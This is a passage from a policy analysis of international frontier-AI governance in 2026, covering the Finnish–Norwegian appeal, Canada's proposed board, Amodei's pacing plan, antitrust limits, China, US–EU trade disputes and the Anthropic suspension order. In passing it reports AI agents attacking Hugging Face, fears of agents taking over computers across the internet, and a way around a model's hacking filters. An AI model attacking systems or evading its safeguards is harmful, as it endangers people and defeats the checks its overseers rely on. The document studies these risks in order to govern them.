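Belfield thought these institutions might take years or decades to build. He counted President Biden's executive order among the existing national rules they could build on, but President Trump revoked it four months after he wrote.

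### What 22 leaders asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it has three parts:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
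- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities.

The original list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Leaders of 8 of the EU's 27 member states signed: Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia and Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. Signatories outside the EU include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The text remained open to other leaders, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*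 (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). France's absence is odd, since it was promoting its own G7 group at the time. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

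Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council. The four absent countries are among the council's five permanent members, and each has a veto. An AI agency built the same way would therefore have to take its hardest cases to governments that had not endorsed it.

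The appeal is not binding and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. It calls for "mandatory" testing by companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the EU already has one for the models with systemic risk that companies sell there. That law, the AI Act, does not itself require independent evaluation, so the Commission could begin with its own rules. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and urged members to explore the institution. No government seems to have published a draft charter for it since.

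### Canada's board and OpenAI's standards

CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body in a Bloomberg interview in mid-September. The model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations that have no legal force. Countries mostly follow them because other members review their progress and because investors notice whether they comply.

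Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the board a different job, saying it would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press. The Financial Stability Board leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. If the Canadian board copied it closely, the AI Office and its counterparts would test the models, and the board would compare their methods and press the slower countries to catch up. If the board tested models itself, it would need its own experts, secure computers and some right of access to the models. Canada has not said which approach it wants.

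According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), Solomon said on 3 December that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". When asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he replied that Canada was working with its allies.

OpenAI proposed in September that the United States should lead the writing of global technical standards. American leadership might make such standards acceptable in Washington, but a technical standard does not come with inspectors or penalties. If the EU wrote the standard into law, the AI Office could enforce it in Europe. If the United States did not do the same, American developers would have the same standard to follow on both sides, but only the EU could fine them for ignoring it.

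### Slowing down, with evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive wants duties that no current law imposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow the rate at which their models become more capable so that safety work can keep up, though he does not propose that they stop training. He says AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet.

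The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
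3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

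These evaluators would be useful to Europe because they would see models before release, when the AI Act may not apply. If Anthropic let them report to the AI Office as well as to American officials, one team could serve both sides. Their independence is less certain. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which is $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's budget. That much money should buy thorough work, but it also gives Accenture a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic. It would be better for a public authority to choose the evaluators and charge the developers.

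Companies that stay out of this voluntary plan face no penalty. In the November essay, Amodei therefore outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. The American Conservative quotes his view that regulation should cover "all US frontier AI companies". If Congress passed such a law and the EU did nothing similar, the speed limits would bind American developers but not France's Mistral, and Americans would have a better complaint about unequal obligations than Europeans do now.

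In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to the industry regulating itself and notes that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors. These points are a good reason to prefer a law to a pledge, but a weaker reason to reject the evaluators, who would check Anthropic too.

Von der Leyen has backed the testing but not the slowdown. She has said Europe will work with countries including Canada on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security, The Canadian Press reports. The appeal she signed calls for independent evaluation but does not directly suggest slowing AI down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

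| Proposal | Main duties | Who would check | Penalty for staying out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Governments supervise developers to a minimum standard | The organisation, by auditing governments | Import bans, perhaps no chips | Academic design |
| International AI Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Governments regulate large training runs | The agency | No advanced chips | Academic design |
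| Stubb and Støre's appeal | Companies test before release; governments share incident reports | Independent evaluators, perhaps a UN institution | None | Signed by 22 leaders at launch; no institution |
| Technology Stability Board (Canada) | Testing before release | The board or national bodies | None announced | Under discussion |
| US-led technical standards (OpenAI) | Developers follow common standards | Whoever adopts the standards | None unless a law adds one | Proposal |
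| Pacing the frontier (Amodei) | Developers admit evaluators and accept speed limits | Embedded evaluators | None unless a law adds one | Evaluators at Anthropic; no speed limit |

### Can rivals lawfully agree to be careful?

In the two-developer game, both companies would gain from a mutual promise to keep their safeguards, but competition law exists to stop rivals from making many such promises. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI development would limit technical development almost by definition.

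Companies can defend such an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, and if customers get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable, and enough competition must remain. Developers could argue that a safer model is a better product. They would find it harder to show that a joint speed limit was indispensable if each could have tested its own models for longer, or if a law could have achieved the same result.

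In 2021, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The Commission also told the carmakers which cooperation was acceptable, such as agreeing on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. It might well be more lenient towards an AI safety agreement, which should make models safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier. A shared test for frontier models is closer to the cooperation the Commission accepted, while a shared limit on capabilities is closer to the agreement it punished.

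US antitrust law also forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of them, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which compares the good and bad effects on competition. Even under that rule, danger to the public is a poor defence. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and unsafe buildings. The Court replied that the law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers who said they had agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

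The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 101, more than three times the share it can take under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A large developer therefore risks a bigger fine for an unlawful agreement on safety than for breaking those rules.

An agreement between developers has the best chance of being lawful if it leaves their commercial decisions alone. For instance, five developers could pay an independent laboratory to write a common test of hacking ability, which any other developer could use and help revise. The laboratory would not share one company's results with another, and would send out only warnings about new dangers. The companies would not discuss prices, customers or release dates. Each would decide when to release its own models and could test more strictly than the rest. But if they also promised not to release any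 model before next June that scored above 50%, they would be agreeing to limit production.

They need a government for that promise. American companies can jointly ask Congress for a limit without breaking antitrust law. If Congress imposes one, each company must obey the statute and doesn't need to agree with its rivals. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

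Short of a law on pacing, American officials could clarify the existing antitrust rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. According to an article in Lawfare, Congress could protect safety cooperation as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also say that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Another Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem. It quotes a leading developer as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

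CityNews reports that Aidan Gomez of Cohere called Amodei's request to loosen antitrust rules a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". The American Conservative similarly predicts a cartel. An exemption limited to testing and incident warnings would largely meet this concern, but one that allowed limits on development speed would not, because the leading companies could use them to protect their lead.

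An American antitrust exemption would also leave developers subject to Article 101, which applies to agreements that restrict competition in the EU even if the companies made them in California. Developers would need assurance from both the American and EU competition authorities. Joint guidance on which safety agreements are acceptable would be a modest deal, but it would remove a real obstacle without requiring a vote in either legislature.

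### Is a rule without China worth having?

Critics of a transatlantic rule say that Chinese developers would ignore it, so dangerous models would appear anyway or Europe and the United States would give up their lead. This objection is stronger against some rules than others.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones (an invented figure). If a rule delays each release by 30 days for testing but lets developers keep working on the next model, the lead in released models falls to about seven months and stays there. If a rule instead slows American progress to 80% of its former speed and China doesn't slow down, the lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and is gone in 40 months. Competition from China is therefore a serious objection to slowing development, but a fairly weak one to requiring testing, audits or incident reports.

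A common rule for the EU and the United States would still be of some use without China. About two thirds of the developers above the EU's compute threshold are American or European, so it would cover most of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an American laboratory, and nothing China did could have prevented that. But a common rule would do little about a dangerous Chinese model with open weights, which anyone in Europe or the United States could download.

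Amodei proposes slowing AI development at home while holding China back. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The controls might protect the lead over China, but they make Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

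The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the problem of checking compliance. It describes four levels of cooperation with China in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where others could detect them, but left out underground tests. Satellites can also count missiles. But a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could tell the difference. Allies might accept each other's evaluators, but China and the United States probably would not.

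The United States and China have nevertheless agreed on smaller steps. On 20 September 2026, senior officials pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reports, and Amodei, in his second essay, credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline works without inspectors, because a country can act on a warning even if it distrusts the sender. It also weakens the argument that cooperation with China is impossible. The United States accepted the hotline in the same autumn that it turned down France's proposal for an incident channel with its allies.

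Allies can start without China and, if necessary, without the United States. Trager and colleagues recommend that a small group consider founding its organisation while wider talks continue, partly because its existence gives others a reason to agree. International financial rules offer some encouragement. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest.

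The EU, Canada, Norway and Australia could agree now to accept the same safety file and the same evaluators for any model on sale in their markets. American developers would need to prepare only one file for all four markets, and withdrawing from all four would cost them more than withdrawing from the EU alone. The group would still need the developer's consent or an American law to inspect a model that its developer kept in California.

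## Political and legal obstacles between Brussels and Washington

A group of the EU, Canada, Norway and Australia would still lack the United States, where most frontier developers work. Brussels and Washington remain divided because they want different things from AI rules and because Europe's digital laws have become part of a trade dispute. The US federal government can make foreign commitments but has no binding duties of its own to offer. Since June 2026, Europeans have also known that Washington can cut off their access to a model overnight.

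### Security in Washington, product safety in Brussels

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised Europe's laws on online content and data protection. The EU signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

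The Trump administration took the same position when it hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the meeting to launch the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, Stan reports. Elon Musk told the meeting that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. His description is fair for new medicines but poor for frontier models, which developers can release in the EU without anyone's permission.

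Washington controls AI when it sees a threat to national security, but its aims differ from the Commission's. The AI Act treats a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws as a product, so the developer has to reduce the risk to anyone in the EU who might suffer from its misuse. An American security official may prefer to keep the ability intact, give it to American defenders first and keep it away from rivals. Both sides would want the same test before release, but they could disagree about the result, because the Commission is mainly interested in whether the filters work and Washington in who holds the model. The EU also counts violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, and there is no reason for a national security test to cover those.

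Henna Virkkunen, also in Chapel Hill, replied that courts and state laws are giving Americans much the same protections. Stan points to Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general in August, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement supports Virkkunen's claim about social media but is weak evidence about frontier AI. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and it usually comes after people have been hurt, which is too late if a model has helped somebody make a biological weapon.

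The White House's own testing is better evidence for her view. The administration reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary but that "we of course did it." The Commission is working on pre-release testing too. If both governments test for the same dangers, they can exchange results even if they disagree about rights. They have also worked together quickly when they saw the same threat. Calcara and Meyers (2026) recall in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two governments agreed on a common list of goods to keep from Russia's arms makers.

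The White House does not plan to publish its testing framework, so European officials cannot tell how much it has in common with theirs. Washington also did not join France's G7 group, despite shared worries about dangerous models.

### Digital rules in a tariff dispute

The US government shares ITIF's complaint that American firms pay most of the cost of EU digital law, and acts on it through trade policy. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. His administration has mostly attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how large platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and its Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their market power.

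When tariffs and digital rules are negotiated together, a government can have good reason to give up a useful rule. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a tariff costs European carmakers 10 and weakening an AI safeguard would add 6 to the expected harm. If Washington offers to drop the tariff in return for a weaker safeguard, Europe gains 4 overall by accepting, although nobody has shown that the safeguard was unnecessary. The carmakers would get the whole 10 even though everybody would share the added risk.

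In a joint statement on trade issued on 21 August 2025, the US capped tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. The two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU's only specific concession on digital regulation was to agree not to introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge large websites. The statement does not mention the AI Act or either of the two laws that Washington complains about most.

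The threats resumed four days later, when Trump said he would impose tariffs on countries that kept their digital taxes and regulations, and limit chip exports to them. In November 2025, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, after the Commission had fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions and named nine possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral.

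None of these threats seems to have mentioned the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. American diplomats had opposed those rules less publicly, in an April 2025 letter to the Commission that criticised the draft Code of Practice. The Commission adopted the Code anyway. Most of the large American developers signed it, so Washington would find it awkward to call it an attack on them.

AI models are getting harder to keep out of the dispute, though. Stan reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which gave OpenAI four months to comply. A fine on OpenAI under that law could now prompt a response against European companies, even if the AI Office had done nothing.

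Trade talks can also produce recognition. In the same joint statement, the two sides said they intended to recognise each other's car standards and promised to make conformity assessment easier in more industrial sectors. They did not mention AI models, but the wording does not exclude them. The Commission could offer to accept American test reports as evidence. Doing so would need no change to the AI Act and would let the Trump administration say it had saved American companies money. But the Commission should not offer this in return for lower tariffs, because if the tests later proved poor, it could not stop accepting them without risking the return of the tariffs.

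### What a state can agree with a foreign power

The binding American duties are in state law, so the EU might try to deal with the states directly. But the US Constitution bans states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. If California signed a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, somebody would probably challenge it in court.

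California might win, because it has already defended a similar arrangement. California and the Canadian province of Quebec both limit greenhouse gas emissions with permits, and since 2014 companies in each place have been able to use the other's permits. The first Trump administration sued over this in 2019. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the arrangement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, partly because California remained free to change its own programme. He also rejected the argument that it interfered with US foreign policy. The Biden administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court has ruled on his decision.

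In an earlier foreign affairs case, in 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe in the Nazi era. It did so because the law conflicted with the president's policy of settling such claims through negotiation, which included an agreement with Germany. The administration could argue that a Californian deal with the Commission conflicts with its policy against foreign AI rules. Its argument would be weaker than in 2003, because the Carolina Principles are not an agreement to settle anything.

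California and the EU can avoid most of this risk by each changing its own rules instead of making an agreement. California's legislature could accept reports written for the AI Office, and the Commission could publish guidance on Californian documents. Each could later reverse its own change. Companies would save almost as much work as under a formal agreement, but neither government could hold the other to its decision.

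### Pre-emption and the new Congress

This solution depends on the state laws remaining in force. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators first turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up in December. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 a few days later, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Unlike the earlier proposals, the FRONTIER Act, proposed in 2026, would create federal duties as well as displace state ones.

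A new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, following the midterm elections of November 2026. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Whichever party leads each chamber, most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Only a narrow range of laws can therefore pass, because they must be acceptable both to some Democrats and to a president who opposes new AI rules.

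| What Congress does | Binding US duties that remain | What the EU could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | State laws | Documents filed in California, New York or Illinois |
| Bans state AI laws and adds no federal duties | Almost none for frontier models | Voluntary test results |
| Replaces state laws with a federal standard | One national law | Compliance with that law, if a competent federal authority enforces it |
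| Sets a federal minimum and lets states go further | Both | Federal documents, plus any stricter state ones |

The second outcome would be the worst for Europe, but the 99 to 1 vote suggests that senators of both parties dislike it. The third would give the Commission a single partner, but could still be a step backwards if the federal standard were weaker than SB 53.

A federal law has some chance of passing, because developers want a single set of rules and the state laws already provide Congress with a text that developers find tolerable. But developers might not accept a federal regulator with the AI Office's powers.

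### The order of 12 June 2026

Mutual recognition also requires each side to have some confidence that the other will behave predictably. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

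Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same model. Fable 5 had filters for dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and had been on sale for three days. Mythos 5 lacked those restrictions and was available only to vetted cyber defenders and scientific partners. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters for some hacking tasks, but the letter gave no details. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that the company reviewed a demonstration and found only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that the same standard could stop every new release in the industry.

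In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the US order blocking foreign access to these models the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, considers the order a reversal. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan had called for exporting the full American "stack" of chips, models and software so that other countries would depend on it.

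European leaders responded mainly by talking about dependence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. At a Paris conference in December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen named the United States alongside China as a country that had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, Hürriyet Daily News reports. She wanted Europe to invest where its dependence was riskiest. At the conference, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. That is a small sum for a continent with about 4% of the world's computing power for AI, and Europe will need American models for years.

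Recognising American approvals would not have protected Europe from this order, because approvals are based on how a model behaves and the order restricted who could use it. A model could pass every American test, satisfy the AI Office and still become unavailable in Europe the next day. An order against all foreign nationals would also bar European evaluators from the model just when they wanted to check the suspect filters. If the Commission relied on American tests alone, it could not then find out whether Washington's concern was justified.

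For European companies, the question is how likely another order is and how much damage it would do. Suppose a hospital group gains 10 a year from an American model and 8 from a weaker European one, and that losing the American model suddenly would cost it 15 (all invented). With a yearly chance p of being cut off, the American model is the better choice if

10 − 15p > 8,

which means that p must be below about 13%. If 60 days' notice reduced the damage from 15 to 5, the hospital group could accept a chance of up to 40%. In June, the damage was probably limited, since hardly anyone could have built much on a model that was three days old, and Anthropic moved its customers to older ones. The same order against a model that European companies had used for a year would hurt far more.

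American commercial interests may persuade Washington to offer such notice. Its American AI Exports Program packages mostly American hardware and software for foreign buyers. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, predicts that the programme's design and success will influence both Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty and the debate about access restrictions. Buyers who fear losing access have a reason to choose alternatives, so a promise of notice and an exception for foreign regulators would help American companies sell. The aviation agreement already requires each side to explain urgent action to the other within 15 days. For a dangerous model, 60 days' notice would be too long, but Washington could at least give the AI Office its reasons within a day.

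### Pax Silica and its second declaration

The United States launched the Pax Silica alliance in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything from minerals and chips to data centres. The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, but there seems to be no public record that it had signed the alliance's second text by early December that year. Pax Silica is not an agreement on safeguards, but it shows how much reassurance European governments wanted before they would sign even a non-binding American text.

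On 27 March 2026, the member states failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate on Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance, because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonise" Europe but disputed reports that it alone was responsible for the delay. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported the initiative, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

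Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission won over the member states' governments by guaranteeing that the declaration would not be legally binding, that the EU would keep its regulatory autonomy, and that the Commission would consult them before each meeting. The Commission also said it was joining on the understanding that the August 2025 trade statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips. But in that statement the United States promised only to try to make such exports easier once European security requirements were in line with its own, so the Commission was right to plan to ask for confirmation.

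Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official flew to the United States to sign the Pax Silica declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June, less than two weeks after the Anthropic order, which evidently did not deter the EU.

The second text, the San Francisco Declaration, followed on 15 November. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A US official expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign a week later, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Anews. EU governments had objected to its vague definitions and to the American term "super intelligence", and had worried about their freedom to regulate. Key4biz's *Pax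 Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes the declaration as political and non-binding, but warns that European governments could coordinate restrictions without a guarantee of access in return.

The declaration, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for "a level playing field for innovation and growth". The phrase appears in a passage about economic coercion and state policies that distort markets, so it refers to unfair competition from outside the group, not to equal safeguards. One of the five working groups the declaration proposes would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and could become a place to criticise the AI Act. Another would cover the security of AI. The National reports that the declaration's definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge whose theft would give an adversary a military advantage. Model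 weights fit that definition well, so the security group could agree on how developers should protect them. Europeans and Americans both want that safeguard, but the EU can influence the result only if it takes part.

Washington may also ask for more than cooperation on supply chains. Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026) reports that, under a draft US State Department letter seen by Reuters in August, Pax Silica's members could not also belong to a rival Chinese coalition on AI. European governments disagree about how to treat China, so such a demand could divide them again.

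### Europe's own weaknesses

Some of the obstacles are European. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package that simplifies its digital laws, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year to August 2028. The delay was partly practical, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But it also followed heavy lobbying by American companies and the US government, who may conclude that pressure can delay European deadlines.

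The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI is intact, but doubts about enforcement remain. Stan reports that on 1 September 2026 the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 providers, mostly about safety and copyright. That is a wide first round, but American officials will not be able to judge from questionnaires how reliable a European approval is. The AI Office has yet to publish an assessment of a frontier model's safeguards, so foreign authorities have no finding to recognise. The first such assessment, even a favourable one, would do more for mutual recognition than another declaration.

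Disagreement among the member states gives Washington a choice of partners. Sweden and Greece joined Pax Silica before the EU did. Calcara and Meyers recall that President Biden's 2025 rule on chip exports, which the Trump administration withdrew, put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states under stricter limits than other EU countries. Some governments insist that the Commission has no role in export controls. Washington could therefore offer individual governments chips or early access to a model in return for their support in Brussels.

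Member state governments can do less to undermine the rules on models themselves, because the Commission enforces these for the whole EU. A government that wants gentler treatment for an American developer can complain to the AI Office but cannot grant an exemption. But member states have kept most of their powers over national security and export controls, so an agreement limited to test results and incident reports would expose fewer of their differences than one that also covered chips, China and who may use a model.

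### A smaller agenda

Calcara and Meyers judge that a "grand strategic agreement" on AI between the EU and the United States "appears unfeasible now". They blame unpredictable US policy, Europe's lack of a common position on China, and an American habit of treating allies as export markets. Two think tanks, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) in Brussels and the Atlantic Council in Washington, published their paper in April 2026. It is about export controls and national security, so it does not settle the narrower question of whether the two sides could recognise each other's safety tests. The paper described the EU as outside Pax Silica, which it has since joined, but the June order closely fits the complaint about unpredictable US policy.

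They suggest regular talks so that neither side surprises the other, joint planning for crises, and closer work with companies so that policies reflect what the technology can do. A small informal group could share information on export controls, such as signs that smugglers are diverting chips. They would start with older types of chip to show Washington that the EU can be useful, since both sides have factories to protect from a flood of Chinese products. In the long run, they would like a club of democracies with a common market for AI.

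Successful cooperation on older chips might build goodwill, but the two sides would learn little from it about testing models. A joint exercise simulating the theft or sudden withdrawal of a model would be more useful for safeguards. Officials would have to decide whom to call, what they could legally say, and whether European evaluators could keep their access.

The EU and the United States took a step towards regular talks in the summer, when an EU delegation went to Washington to work out the scope and level of a technology dialogue covering frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commission's spokesman set one condition: "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Accepting American test results as evidence would meet that condition.
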